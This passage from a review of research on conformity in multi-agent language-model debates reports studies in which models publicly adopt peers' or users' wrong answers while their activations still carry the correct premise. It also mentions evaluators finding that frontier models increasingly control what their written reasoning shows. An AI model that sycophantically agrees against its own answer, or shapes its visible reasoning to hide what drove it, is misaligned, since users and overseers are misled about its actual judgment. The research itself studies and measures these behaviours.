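In an older design, agents answer privately only before and after the discussion. Baltaji, Hemmatian and Varshney (2024), in *Conformity, Confabulation, and Impersonation*, assigned different nationalities to copies of GPT-3.5-Turbo and put them in groups of five to discuss questions about international relations. Each agent answered alone, took part in a debate or a collaborative discussion, and answered alone again. Before the discussion, the experimenters removed agents whose first answers didn't fit survey results from their assigned country.

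Some agents changed position in the discussion but returned to their first answer in private, much as some of Asch's subjects did. In debates that began with four agents against one, 46.5% of the lone dissenters gave their original answer again at the end. On average, 43% of the answers these agents stated during the debate differed from their original answer.

Baltaji and colleagues interpret such reversals as conformity, but the reversals were most common in groups where all five agents had started with the same answer. Among agents in those groups that ended on their first answer, 71% of the answers they gave in between were different, although no agent in the group had begun with an opposing view. The agents may have been reacting to the opinions they expected from other nationalities. Agents chosen to speak first often changed their answer when they knew only who the others were. Baltaji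 and colleagues also used a model to summarize each agent's position during the debate, and they report that it sometimes made mistakes.

The final private answers weren't dependable either. After debates, 15.59% of them matched neither the agent's first answer nor anything any agent had said, compared with 8.85% after collaborative discussions. Baltaji and colleagues compare these answers to confabulation, the invention of memories seen in some clinical conditions, but also mention randomness as a possible cause. GPT-3.5-Turbo is old and weak by current standards, so the percentages probably don't apply to newer models. With any model, though, comparing one private answer before the debate with one after is no substitute for a no-peer control.

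### Private ratings from people

Judging whether agents behave like people requires private answers from people in the same kind of discussion. *DEBATE* (Chuang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) collected them from 2,832 people in the United States, who discussed 107 contested topics in 708 groups of four. Participants first privately rated their agreement with a statement on a six-point scale from −2.5 to +2.5. In each of three rounds, they wrote a short public post and then chatted with a different partner for four minutes. At the end, they privately rated the statement again. The message total is 36,383 in the abstract but 30,707 in the tables.

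Chuang and colleagues then had language models play the participants. Each agent received a person's demographic details, first private rating and first post, and the agents carried on the discussion among themselves. To measure convergence, the researchers calculated how much the spread of opinions in each group changed:

ΔSD = SD_final − SD_initial

ΔSD is the change in the standard deviation (SD) of the four members' stances, so a negative value means they moved closer together. If two members start at −2.5 and two at +2.5, the SD is 2.5. If they end at −0.5 and +0.5, the SD is 0.5 and ΔSD is −2.

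On seven topics with a known scientific answer, such as whether the planets' positions at birth influence personality, the human groups hardly converged in either their posts or their private ratings. The groups of agents converged much more in both. The convergence in their private ratings is evidence that agreement between agents is not always merely public.

It isn't clear that the discussion moved them, though, because the starting ratings came from people and the final ratings came from models. A model that tends to give moderate ratings would shrink the spread even if its agents never exchanged a message. A no-peer control would show how much of the convergence comes from this tendency. Training Llama 3.1 8B on human messages brought its groups much closer to the human pattern, although the training used only single messages and never rewarded a group for continuing to disagree.

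### From a stated preference to a conversation

If a private answer reflects something stable about an agent, it should help predict what the agent does next. Mooney, Woldense and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Agents Behaviorally Coherent?*, tested this on nine topics, from taxes and immigration to Coca-Cola and Pepsi. They asked each agent to rate a statement from 1 to 5, and used nine yes-or-no questions to estimate how easily others could sway it. They then paired the agents for a conversation and had an LLM judge rate from 1 to 5 how much the two agreed by the end.

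In all seven models tested, pairs of agents whose stated preferences had similar ratings agreed more than pairs with different ones. In the detailed analysis of Qwen2.5 7B, even pairs with ratings of 1 and 5 had average agreement scores between 3.5 and 3.7. Fewer than 1% of all conversations scored below 3. The pattern persisted when the prompts gave the agents a leaning towards one side.

To estimate how much disagreement was missing, Mooney and colleagues assumed that complete opposites should disagree as strongly as identical agents agree. Identical pairs averaged about 4.2, so opposites should average 6 − 4.2, or 1.8, which is half the observed score of 3.6. The assumption is questionable, since people with opposite views often find some common ground in a polite conversation. But we can see without it that the agents' disagreements were mostly absent from their conversations.

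Agents that described themselves as easy to sway generally agreed more. But among pairs with opposite preferences, where openness should matter most, only 6 of 28 combinations of openness levels produced more agreement than two stubborn agents did.

Pairs of agents that both rejected a statement received agreement scores 0.62 points lower on average than pairs that both accepted it. This odd gap may come partly from scoring errors, since a small judge model could easily confuse rejecting the statement with rejecting the partner's view, the same ambiguity that makes "I agree" hard to score.

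Mooney and colleagues call the stated preference an internal state, although it is also generated text. They didn't ask for it again after the conversation, so an agent that rated taxes at 1 and then agreed with a supporter of taxes may have changed its mind or only been polite. A second private rating would help tell which. Without one, the test shows only that an agent's private answer poorly predicts how much it will disagree in conversation.

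### The private answer has a framing too

The main objection to all these methods is that the wording of a private prompt can influence the answer too. Models learn from many stories, interviews and letters in which people confide their doubts. Telling a model that its reply is confidential may lead it to express doubts as well, whatever it would otherwise have answered.

Some of the prompts in the dual-channel study strengthen this objection. The manager's role description states that, on the documented evidence alone, the manager would be inclined to delay the promotion. The policy director's description contains a similar line about the climate bill. The private answers in these scenarios may therefore repeat the assigned role. The climate scenario goes further, because its past favour is an earlier campaign in which the director's organization supported the chair publicly despite private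 reservations and later received funding. An agent that endorses the bill in public and objects in private is following the pattern described in its prompt.

The hints in the prompts can't explain all the differences, because the manuscript scenario contains neither hint and produced the largest differences. The confidential label also had almost no effect without pressure to agree. Similarly, private confidence bets hardly changed when Prasad and Nguyen made them public. The label seems to matter mainly when the agent has a reason to hide its answer. We would expect this from an agent that has a view to hide, but also from an agent that is good at writing characters with views to hide.

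Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues accept this limit, calling the off-the-record reply "a comparative output channel, not a privileged readout of belief". Their result still matters for scoring debates. If an agent concedes only when its superior can see the reply, the concession depends on the audience, and we can conclude this without deciding which of the two answers is the real one.

An experimenter could test the framing by changing who reads the confidential reply. The manager might write once to a colleague who wants the candidate promoted and once to a colleague who doesn't. If the confidential reply follows each reader's preference, it is no better a guide to a settled position than the public reply. If it stays the same for both colleagues and only the reply to the sponsor differs, this strengthens the case that the manager has a stable answer behind the public concession.

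A model's written reasoning isn't clearly better evidence than its private reply. By late 2026, evaluators were finding that frontier models increasingly solved hard problems without visible reasoning and had become better at controlling what their reasoning showed when asked to. The sponsor may therefore have influenced a model even if its written reasoning never mentions the sponsor.

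## What do activations show when an agent gives in?

An experimenter can record activations while an agent gives its public answer, which avoids the problem of how to word a private prompt. Ni and Zou recorded them in four open-weight models just after a unanimous majority had stated a wrong answer. If the activations of agents that joined the majority still showed a trace of their original view, that would suggest the agents had complied without accepting the majority's answer.

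In their first attempt, the experimenters had agents answer multiple-choice questions, then searched the activations for each agent's original letter at the point where it stated its final one. The original letter ranked first for only about 6% of the agents that had given in. This doesn't establish that peers had persuaded nearly all the rest, because the method also missed disagreements that the experimenters had deliberately created. When a coordinator told agents which letter to report regardless of their own answer, the experimenters knew that the two letters differed, yet the agent's own letter ranked first in 0 of 1,000 cases.

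### A country nobody mentions

Ni and Zou then looked for a premise behind the answer, using *two-hop* questions, which take two facts to answer. To name the capital of the country that contains the Sagrada Familia, a model has to connect the church to Spain and Spain to Madrid. Spain is the *bridge*, and it appears in neither the question nor the answer. If "Spain" shows up in the activations, the model can't have copied it from the conversation.

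The agent first answers alone. If it is right, three scripted peers, like Asch's confederates, all give the same wrong answer, such as Rome. The program takes that answer from another two-hop question with a different bridge, here Italy, which the peers don't mention either. A moderator then asks the agent to answer again. The experimenters record the activations at the last token before the new answer and check whether Spain ranks higher in them than a control, the bridge of an unrelated question.

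The test only makes sense for facts that a model has learned. Ni and Zou therefore kept a question only if the model could complete each step separately and both together, which excluded more than 90% of the 45,595 questions in their main source. Capitals are the clearest example but provide little of the evidence, because only 14 agents, all running on the same model, gave in on a question about a capital. Most of the results come from questions about birthplaces and universities, such as one asking for the country where someone was born, with the city as the bridge.

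### Two ways to read a middle layer

The older of the two readouts, the *logit lens*, takes the vector h_ℓ from layer ℓ and treats it as if it had come from the last layer:

softmax(W_U norm(h_ℓ))

Here norm is the model's usual rescaling step, W_U is the matrix that produces the token scores, and softmax turns those scores into probabilities. The method assumes that all layers encode information in the same way, which is often wrong for earlier layers.

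The *Jacobian lens*, or J-lens, corrects for these differences between layers. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, calculate how a small change to the vector at layer ℓ and position *t* would affect the last layer's vectors at that position and every later one, t′. A matrix of derivatives, called a Jacobian, describes the effect in one context. They average these matrices over many positions and 1,000 prompts:

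J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t], with t′ ≥ t

The lens then applies the average matrix before the usual last step:

softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

If J_ℓ were the identity matrix, which leaves vectors unchanged, the result would be the logit lens. The averaging picks out words that a vector tends to make the model produce across many contexts, now or later. A word can rank highly even if the model never writes it in the current reply.

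Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) gives a two-hop example. Claude completes the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8", and the J-lens shows "spider" partway through the layers. When the researchers replaced the "spider" pattern with the "ant" pattern, Claude answered "6". In this case, the second step of the calculation used the word the lens had found.

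Each J-lens direction stands for a single token, but many names span several tokens. Ni and Zou therefore look up the first token of each main word in a name and use the best rank among them. They count a hit at a layer if that rank is in the top 100, out of a vocabulary of 128,256 to 262,144 tokens. The reading for an agent is the share of the chosen layers with a hit for the original bridge, minus the share with a hit for the control. For example, if "Spain" is in the top 100 at seven of eight layers and the control is at one, the reading is 7/8 − 1/8, or 0.75.

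With so many layers and thresholds to choose from, a researcher could easily find a favourable combination by chance. Ni and Zou reduced this risk by choosing the layers on a separate set of questions and registering their hypotheses before they ran each model's test.

### What was left after giving in

The table shows how often agents gave in to three peers, and the average readings for those that did.

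| Model | Gave in | Original bridge, J-lens | Original bridge, logit lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 0.85 | 0.06 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 0.22 | 0.00 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 0.24 | 0.05 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 0.03 | 0.00 |

In the first three models, agents stated the majority's answer while the bridge to their own answer was still readable in their activations. Qwen3.5-4B had by far the highest reading, but from only about 55 agents, because its agents rarely gave in. In Llama, the reading was barely above zero.

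On matching questions, giving in lowered the reading in all four models. The reading fell to 89% of its value when peers agreed in Qwen3.5-4B, 52% in Qwen3.6-27B, 28% in Gemma and 6% in Llama. Comparing groups of agents that answered different sets of questions can be misleading. In Qwen3.5-4B, such a comparison gave a higher reading for agents that gave in than for agents whose peers had agreed with them (0.85 against 0.63), which could make it seem that conforming had strengthened the bridge.

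The bridge also weakens as a debate goes on. Among 49 Qwen3.5-4B agents that gave in at every round, the average reading fell from 0.86 in the first round of peer pressure to 0.54 in the third.

Agents that gave in represented the peers' bridge too, with average readings of 0.40 in Qwen3.5-4B, 0.16 in Qwen3.6-27B and 0.21 in Gemma. The readings were 0.03 or less when a single peer only mentioned the wrong answer and the agent kept its own. The higher readings don't establish that the agents adopted the premise behind the majority's answer, because most of the wrong answers were compatible with many bridges. An agent about to write "Italy" may represent Milan just because the two words are associated, and Ni and Zou reasonably decline to call this an inference.

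How often agents gave in also depended on which step the peers attacked. When the peers named the correct bridge and got only the second step wrong, Llama's agents gave in 8% of the time instead of 90%. When the peers named a wrong bridge as well as a wrong answer, Gemma's agents gave in 52% of the time instead of 25%. A conformity rate measured with one kind of argument may therefore be a poor predictor of the rate with another kind.

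### Hiding the agent's first answer

In the main test, the agent could still see its first answer, so the model might have recovered Spain by working backwards from "Madrid". To test this, Ni and Zou ran the peer round again with the first answer replaced by the words "(answer submitted)". In another version, the agent gave its first answer only after its peers had spoken.

| Model | Gave in, answer hidden | Original bridge, answer hidden | Gave in, no first answer | Original bridge, no first answer |
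|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 89% | 0.43 | 62% | 0.50 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 73% | 0.29 | 77% | 0.28 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 36% | 0.37 | 43% | 0.21 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 71% | 0.25 | 60% | 0.39 |

Hiding Qwen3.5-4B's own short answer from it raised its rate of giving in from 8% to 89%. Most of the model's firmness depended on being able to read what it had already written, but someone who saw only the main test would have called it very hard to sway. This fits earlier experiments by Kumaran and colleagues and by Jang and colleagues, in which visible answers also made models more stable. Llama, however, gave in less often with its answer hidden.

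The bridge was readable in all four models, so they can compute it from the question alone. This strengthens the finding in one respect, because the reading doesn't depend on the agent's earlier message. But it also weakens the idea that the agent still holds a view it has given up in public, since the bridge was also present in the last two columns, where the agent had no earlier answer to give up. The reading is better evidence that the model works out the premise of the correct answer each time someone asks the question, even when it then writes the majority's answer. Ni and Zou call such an agent a "silent dissenter", but they define the dissent as a represented premise and say that it doesn't establish a belief.

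### Pushing the bridge back in

A readable bridge might have no influence on what the agent writes. To find out, Ni and Zou strengthened it and watched for a change in the answer. In agents that had given in, they replaced the vector **h** at one layer with

**h** + α‖**h**‖**d**

where **d** is the bridge's J-lens direction, scaled to length one, and α sets the strength of the push. They then checked whether the most likely next token was the start of the agent's original answer.

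At α = 0.2, the original bridge restored the original answer in 41% of cases for Qwen3.5-4B and 19% for Qwen3.6-27B, compared with 8% and 9% for the control bridge and 6% and 5% for random directions. In Gemma, the original bridge restored the answer in at most 4% of cases, no better than the control, and in Llama it never did. Pushing along the direction of the original answer restored that answer in 66% to 98% of cases across all four models, so the method could change the answers of each model.

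In the two Qwen models, the step from Spain to Madrid still worked after the agent had sided with the majority. The evidence is stronger for the smaller model. Ni and Zou chose α after seeing the results, and for Qwen3.6-27B the confidence interval for the original bridge (14% to 25%) touches the one for the control (5% to 14%).

Gemma's result is harder to interpret. Its bridge was about as readable as Qwen3.6-27B's, but strengthening it had no effect. Gemma may use the bridge at another position or in a form that the J-lens direction doesn't match, or the bridge may play no part in producing the answer.

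*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (Kawada and Kellis, 2026), a much larger study, also found that models don't always act on what they can detect. It gave twelve models candidate answers from outside sources. In some trials the models only had to check a candidate, and in others they had to solve the problem with the candidate in view. On problems with logical constraints, models adopted 93% to 100% of the wrong candidates that they had correctly rejected when asked to check them. In a Llama model, the researchers could decode the result of the check from the activations, but pushing the activations along the direction that encoded it barely changed the decision. The corresponding push did change Gemma's decisions. Researchers therefore have to test whether decodable information affects the answer for each model and each kind of information.

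An agent in a debate could behave the same way. If A concedes that fares should stay, it might still reject B's funding argument when asked to assess it separately, and neither response would be a transcription error.

### Why a zero means less than a high reading

Ni and Zou also read the bridge in agents that a coordinator had ordered to state a given answer, whatever they believed. Nearly all of them complied. No one had given these agents a reason to change their minds, but their readings for the original bridge were much lower than when they answered alone. The readings fell from 0.73 to 0.25 in Qwen3.5-4B, from 0.63 to 0.04 in Qwen3.6-27B, from 0.79 to 0.01 in Gemma, and from 0.48 to 0.00 in Llama.

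An agent that already knows what to write probably doesn't need to work out the two steps. Its activations then contain no bridge to read, although it could still produce the correct answer if asked. A near-zero reading can therefore come from an agent that was persuaded, is following orders, or copied its peers without considering the question. It can also come from a lens that doesn't suit the model.

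A reading well above zero is good evidence that the model had computed the bridge by the time it gave the majority's answer, because the bridge was normally absent from the conversation and the control subtracts the hits that an unrelated name would get. Such a reading doesn't show that the agent would return to Madrid once the peers had left. An experimenter could test this by asking the same agents again in private and checking whether those with high readings return to their first answer more often than those with low readings.

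Llama's reading of 0.03 in the main test is weak evidence that agents dropped their premise when they gave in, because the reading rose to 0.25 when the experimenters hid the first answer. Llama's results are also hard to compare with the other models' because its prompt format was different and put the peers' statements in the user's turn.

The readings also depend on the cutoff of 100. The next table shows how they change if a hit must rank in the top 10 or only in the top 500.

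| Model | Top 10 | Top 100 | Top 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.12 | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.41 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.56 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.21 |

The evidence that a trace exists is stronger than the evidence for any particular estimate of its size. Only Qwen3.5-4B would show silent dissent with the strictest cutoff, while all four models would with the loosest. Ni and Zou had planned to use a cutoff of 10, but no layers of the first model qualified on the practice questions, so they switched to 100 before running any tests. They also compared the ranks directly, without a cutoff, and the J-lens ranked the original bridge above the control in every model. Averaged on a logarithmic scale, the original bridge's rank was about 25 times better than the control's in Qwen3.5-4B and 3 to 7 times better in the others.

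The J-lens's advantage over the logit lens is less certain. For Qwen3.6-27B and Llama, the experimenters selected layers in which the J-lens did better on practice questions. The comparison is fairer for Gemma, because they chose its layers without looking at the logit lens. In Gemma, the two lenses gave similar readings for agents that kept their answer (0.61 and 0.54) but different ones for agents that gave in (0.24 and 0.05). Without a cutoff, however, the logit lens did slightly better. It also ranked the bridge above the control, but mostly outside the top 100.

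### Counting unspoken votes

If many agents gave in while still computing the right answer, a group might decide better by counting the answers its members represent internally instead of the answers they state. Ni and Zou tried this in unscripted debates between three copies of a model. They defined each agent's *latent vote* as the candidate answer with the best average J-lens rank.

After one round of discussion, the most common stated answer was slightly more accurate than the most common latent vote in all four models. The figures were 76% against 71% for Qwen3.5-4B, 78% against 70% for Qwen3.6-27B, 81% against 79% for Gemma and 71% against 69% for Llama. In the next two rounds, stated answers remained at least as accurate as latent votes in every model except Qwen3.6-27B. Its stated accuracy fell to 30% and then 44%, while its latent votes stayed between 66% and 69%. Ni and Zou couldn't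 find the cause of the drop, but conformity doesn't explain it, because of the 648 agents that had been right, 414 switched to an answer no peer had given and only 2 adopted a peer's answer.

Free debates also produced few silent dissenters to study. On facts the models knew, agents switched from the right answer to a peer's wrong one 29 times in Llama and 6, 3 and 2 times in the other models. The 29 Llama agents had an average reading of 0.20 for their original bridge, well above the 0.03 from the scripted test. But their readings were no different from those of agents that had kept their answer when a peer was wrong, so an evaluator couldn't have used them to tell which agents had given in.

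### Where the answer changes

Other studies have followed the answer itself through the layers and found the correct one losing out. In *When Truth Is Overridden* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a user stated a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question and seven models, most with around seven billion parameters, then chose one. They agreed with the user 63.7% of the time on average. To see when this happened, Wang and colleagues applied the logit lens at every layer and scaled each option's score l_x to lie between 0 and 1:

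DS(x) = (l_x − l_min) / (l_max − l_min)

An option scores 1 if it leads at a given layer and 0 if it comes last. In Llama 3.1 8B, the correct and wrong options scored about the same in the first ten layers. The correct option then pulled ahead when the prompt contained no user opinion. When the prompt included one, the user's option took the lead around layer 19 of 32, and the correct option never built a strong lead. The user's opinion therefore seems to have prevented a preference for the correct option from forming, which makes the word "overridden" a little misleading.

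Kumarappan and Mujoo (2026), in *Not Just RLHF*, studied the same model with a setup closer to a debate. Three named peers argued for a wrong answer, followed by a line stating that all three agreed. Llama switched to that answer on 75.75% of 400 questions it had answered correctly with high confidence. To locate the change, they used *activation patching*. They ran each question with and without the peers, copied the vector at one layer from the run without peers into the run with peers, and measured how much of the correct answer's lost probability this restored.

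Patching at layers 10 to 12 restored nothing, presumably because later layers attended to the peers' messages again and reversed the patch's effect. Restoration began at layer 14, and patching at layer 18 or later recovered 96.8% of the loss, so the peers' messages had almost all of their harmful effect by layer 18. Patches near the output are less informative because they replace almost everything that determines the answer, so Wang and colleagues' own patching test, at layer 32, confirms little about where the shift begins.

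These studies report overlapping layers for Llama 3.1 8B but describe the location differently. Wang and colleagues report layers 16 to 19 and call them late, while Kumarappan and Mujoo report layers 14 to 18, call them middle layers, and present this as a contrast. *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy* (Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen, 2026) also uses "late" for layer 17 of the same model, where the wrong answer overtakes the right one.

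Joswin and colleagues go further and argue that the correct answer is erased. They trained probes to read the correct letter from activations recorded on medical exam questions without hints. They also added hints to the questions, such as that a board-certified physician thinks the answer is B. When the physician's wrong hint changed Gemma 2 9B's answer, the probes' accuracy fell from above 90% to about 5% in the later layers, below the 25% expected from guessing among four letters.

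A simpler explanation for this result is that the probe had learned to read the letter the model was about to write. Without a hint, the model had answered these questions correctly, so that letter was also the correct one. Such a probe would do just as well on those runs as one that read the correct letter, but it would fail on nearly every question where the hint changed the answer. Kumarappan and Mujoo's final-layer probe behaves much like this. It found the correct letter 88.5% of the time in the condition where 10.25% of answers had switched, 18.8% where 75.75% had switched, and 0.5% where 99.75% had switched.

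One of Joswin and colleagues' examples also suggests that the knowledge survived. Asked to reason aloud about a patient with diabetes, Gemma correctly worked out that the patient's bicarbonate would be low, but then chose the physician's option, in which it was high. The hint changed the letter Gemma chose but not its reasoning, which is a good reason to read a premise instead of an answer. According to Ni and Zou, *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) likewise reports that some attention heads, the parts of a layer that bring in information from earlier tokens, still signal that a claim is wrong while the model endorses it.

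The results conflict more seriously on authority. When Wang and colleagues had users describe themselves as beginners or experts, agreement changed by no more than 4.4 percentage points in any model. In Joswin and colleagues' tests, a hint from a physician swayed models far more than the same hint from a first-year student. Wang and colleagues put the opinion before the question and Joswin and colleagues put it after, which may explain the difference, but the experiments also differed in subject and wording. An evaluator can't tell from either result whether a debater will defer to a senior partner.

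### A friendly goodbye

Most of these readouts targeted something specific, such as a country or a letter. A probe can also target persuasion in general, which seems closer to what a debate evaluator wants. In *How Do LLMs Persuade?*, Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana (2025) trained a linear probe on activations from Llama 3.2 3B as it processed conversations that GPT-4o had written, with about 100 examples each of successful and failed persuasion. They then applied the probe after every turn of other conversations, including some in which one person asked another to donate to a charity.

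In one of these, the listener refused with "I just can't see doing that" and later explained that they chose their own charities. The probe's estimated likelihood that persuasion had succeeded dropped sharply at the refusal, as it should. But it jumped back up at turns 19 and 20, when the two wished each other a good day. Jaipersaud and colleagues conclude that the probe had classified positive sentiment as persuasion.

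This is a single conversation, but results for the whole set also suggest that pleasantries make the probe less accurate. The probe distinguished successes from failures best at turns 8, 10 and 12, when people usually said whether they would donate. It did worse near the end, even with more of the conversation as input. In a set of AI-written conversations, where the decision usually came in the last turn or two, performance peaked near the end.

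The activations in this study came from a separate model reading the transcript, not from the person or model being persuaded. The probe therefore had the same evidence as an LLM judge and could make the same mistakes. Training a probe on the agent's own activations would remove that limitation, but the probe might still mistake a warm tone for persuasion. If most persuaded agents in the training data write warmly, warmth will help the probe predict the labels.

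In the bus-fare debate, such a probe might indicate that B had persuaded A in turn 3, even though A had only praised B's point. An experimenter can test for this by adding compliments and polite farewells to messages from agents that keep their stance, and removing them from messages in which agents change sides. If the probe's estimates change with the compliments rather than the stance, the probe is measuring courtesy.

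## Is there a stable internal state for the text to misreport?

When an agent's concession doesn't match its private answer or its activations, it is tempting to say that the text misreports what the model holds. In the bus-fare debate, this would mean that A still favours abolition when it writes, "I concede. Fares should stay." The claim depends on four premises:

1. The model has a state that counts as A's position on fares.
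2. Some readout measures that state.
3. The state persists from turn to turn.
4. A's text departs from it.

If any of these is false, the conclusion doesn't follow. For example, a model that works out a new answer every turn can write "abolish" and later "keep", and both answers can accurately reflect its state at the time.

### What would count as a position

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, reject the argument that a language model can't hold views because it only predicts the next token. An investor who cares only about making a profit still needs beliefs about companies to do so. Similarly, keeping track of what is true could help a model predict text. They argue that whether any model does this is largely an empirical question.

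The same two philosophers later proposed standards for answering it. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, set four requirements for calling an internal representation belief-like, each of which it can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- *Accuracy*: the judgments decoded from it are mostly right on questions the model should be able to answer.
- *Coherence*: the judgments are logically consistent and survive rewording.
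- *Uniformity*: the same decoding method works across subjects.
- *Use*: the model relies on the representation when it produces text.

Nobody can check a readout's accuracy on bus fares, because the question has no established correct answer. Herrmann and Levinstein exclude contested claims from accuracy tests for this reason, although they would like to know what models think about them. An evaluator would have to validate the readout on settled facts and then assume uniformity to apply it to fares. That is a big assumption, since "Fares should be abolished" is a recommendation, and a model may not represent it as true or false.

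We can also define a position by the model's answers. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) defines a model's *default belief* as the stance it consistently states as an ordinary helpful assistant with no incentive to lie. The researchers check for one by asking each question five times. If A answers "abolish" only 60% of the time whatever anyone tells it, as assumed earlier, five answers will seldom all agree, so A would rarely count as having a default belief about fares.

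### What a probe may be tracking

Levinstein and Herrmann trained probes on the activations of LLaMA 30B, an early open-weight model, using true and false statements about subjects such as animals and cities. The probes were right 81–83% of the time on scientific facts, but only 37–41% of the time on negated versions such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", which is worse than guessing. Adding the original facts and some negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated facts only to 53–60%. A probe with this weakness would be of little use in a debate between "abolish fares" and "do not abolish fares".

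More varied training data might solve the problem with negation, but Levinstein and Herrmann expect other coincidences to remain. True statements about settled facts are nearly always commonly believed and accepted by scientists, so a probe could learn to detect either of those properties instead of truth. Even an accurate probe might not reveal the model's own view. If your uncle is always wrong about stock prices, you can forecast them well by reversing his advice. Your forecasts would depend on him, but they wouldn't be his opinions, and he would still invest according to what he believes.

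Von Klinski and colleagues tested earlier probes on examples in which the true answer broke an instruction. In one, the model had to answer "What is 7+6?" in square brackets, and the two candidate replies were "(13)" and "[11]". Nearly all the earlier probes tended to rank the wrong reply that followed the instruction above the right one that broke it. This is a serious problem for debates, because an agent told to defend fares is following an instruction when it defends them, and a probe could easily register that obedience as a judgment that fares should stay.

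They then trained a new probe that included cases where the instructions required a false answer. They tested it on true and false replies that both followed the same persona prompt, such as one for a flat-earther. For Llama 3.3 70B, the probe had an average AUROC of 0.976, so it almost always scored the true replies higher. This is good evidence that a model can still distinguish true from false when prompted to play someone who gets the facts wrong. But the test covered only single exchanges, so it doesn't show whether the distinction would last through a long conversation.

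### A factuality direction over a conversation

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, studied this mainly in Gemma 3 27B. They wrote yes-or-no questions with known answers, such as whether sound can travel through the vacuum of space. For each question, they filled in the model's reply with "Yes" and with "No", and recorded the activations at the answer word each time. A linear classifier learned to separate the factual answers from the others. The direction it found in the activations is called the *factuality direction*.

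Let φ(q, a) be the classifier's score for answer *a* to question *q*, with higher scores for answers that look more factual. If a⁺ is the factual answer and a⁻ the other one, the margin over a set of questions is

margin = Σ_i [φ(q_i, a_i⁺) − φ(q_i, a_i⁻)]

A question whose factual answer scores 2 and whose other answer scores −1 adds 3 to the margin. If the two scores swap, the question adds −3. Lowering both scores equally doesn't change the margin, which is useful because one of the conversations made all the answers look somewhat less factual.

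The direction might show only which answer the model expects to give. To test this, Lampinen and colleagues told the model that it was "opposite day" and gave it two examples of reversed answers. The margin became negative even for basic science, and the share of right answers to general questions fell from 99.0% to 11.8%. Telling a model to give wrong answers presumably doesn't change what it has learned about sound, so this first direction was a poor measure of factuality. The researchers therefore added opposite-day examples, labelled with the real facts, to the training data and used the resulting direction in their later tests.

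They then replayed two conversations as though Gemma had written them, although it hadn't. One was a published conversation about whether the model was conscious. In the other, the model promoted the spiritual power of chakras and ended up calling itself a god. The margin stayed roughly the same for general questions but turned negative for questions about each conversation's topic. Gemma's answers changed in much the same way, as the table shows.

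| Questions | Correct with no conversation | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Facts about the model | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | 0% |

The readout stayed stable for general facts, which rules out the simplest explanation, that a long conversation breaks the readout or reverses it for everything. But after the chakras conversation, the model also got many more questions about itself wrong. The number of conversations was small, and the chakras result is easier to interpret than the one about consciousness, because whether a model is conscious is not settled.

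Gemma's margin also turned negative when it wrote its own side of the consciousness conversation. The effect was somewhat weaker in a 12-billion-parameter version and nearly absent in a 4-billion-parameter one.

### One model on both sides of an argument

The test closest to a debate used a script in which two language models argue about whether they are conscious. Gemma processed the script, treating each side's messages in turn as its own. After a few turns, the margin for questions about consciousness swung back and forth depending on which side it was playing.

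If an evaluator took the reading from one side's turn as the model's real position, the other side's message would look insincere, and a reading taken one turn later would reverse that verdict. Similarly, in the bus-fare debate, a probe that indicated "abolish" in turn 1 and "keep" in turn 4 might show only the side that A had just argued for.

Lampinen and colleagues favour a *role-play* account, in which the conversation cues a character and the model's representations adapt to fit it, rather than a change in the model's knowledge or "beliefs". Replaying someone else's script changed the representations about as much as a real conversation did, which supports their view because the model never had to arrive at the claims itself. Science-fiction stories had much less effect, even one about a language model becoming conscious, so appearing to have made a claim seems to matter more than reading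 about it.

Another explanation is that the direction stopped representing factuality for these topics. Herrmann and Levinstein note that a truth direction that flips with the subject counts as a different decoding scheme, so it fails their uniformity standard. If so, Gemma might still represent the chakra claims as false, but in a form the classifier misreads. The margin can't distinguish this from a real change in what the model represents as true. Lampinen and colleagues recorded the activations after the answer was in place, so they also couldn't test whether the model uses the direction when it chooses an answer.

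A separate steering experiment gives another reason for caution. The researchers found that pushing Gemma's activations in a particular direction made it more likely to answer "Yes". After the chakras conversation, the same push made it more likely to answer "No" to questions about chakras. For the consciousness questions, the push had similar effects before and after the conversation.

Role-play doesn't always have such large effects. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had models play historical figures such as Darwin and probed the models' internal representations of false claims those figures would have believed. Prompting Llama 3.3 70B to play a character changed its answers but barely changed these representations. Even training it on 300 in-character answers moved the probe score for these claims only 5% of the way from the average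 score for false statements to the average for true ones. When challenged with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree," the trained model maintained the false claims 14.2% of the time and true claims from the same era 64.9% of the time, so a general tendency to back down when challenged doesn't fully explain the low rate for false claims.

Deeper character training moved the score by 12% and raised the rate at which the model stood by false claims to 62.3%. Some roles may therefore change only what the model writes, while others also change how it represents the claims.

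The two studies differ in model, subject and probe, but the most important difference may be what was already in the conversation. Sturgeon and colleagues' prompts described a character, while Lampinen and colleagues' scripts had the model itself make claims on the disputed topic for several turns. A debate is more like the scripts because the agent's own arguments stay in its input, so we should expect readings to be less stable in debates than in a simple persona test. No experiment here compares the two directly.

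Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether a belief has to be stable over time. They suggest it may be reasonable to require some stability within a conversation, so that new information doesn't generally cause a model to drop its beliefs. An agent that changes its mind in response to good evidence could still meet this requirement, but the swings in the consciousness script followed the change of speaker rather than good evidence.

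### Does the text depart from the state?

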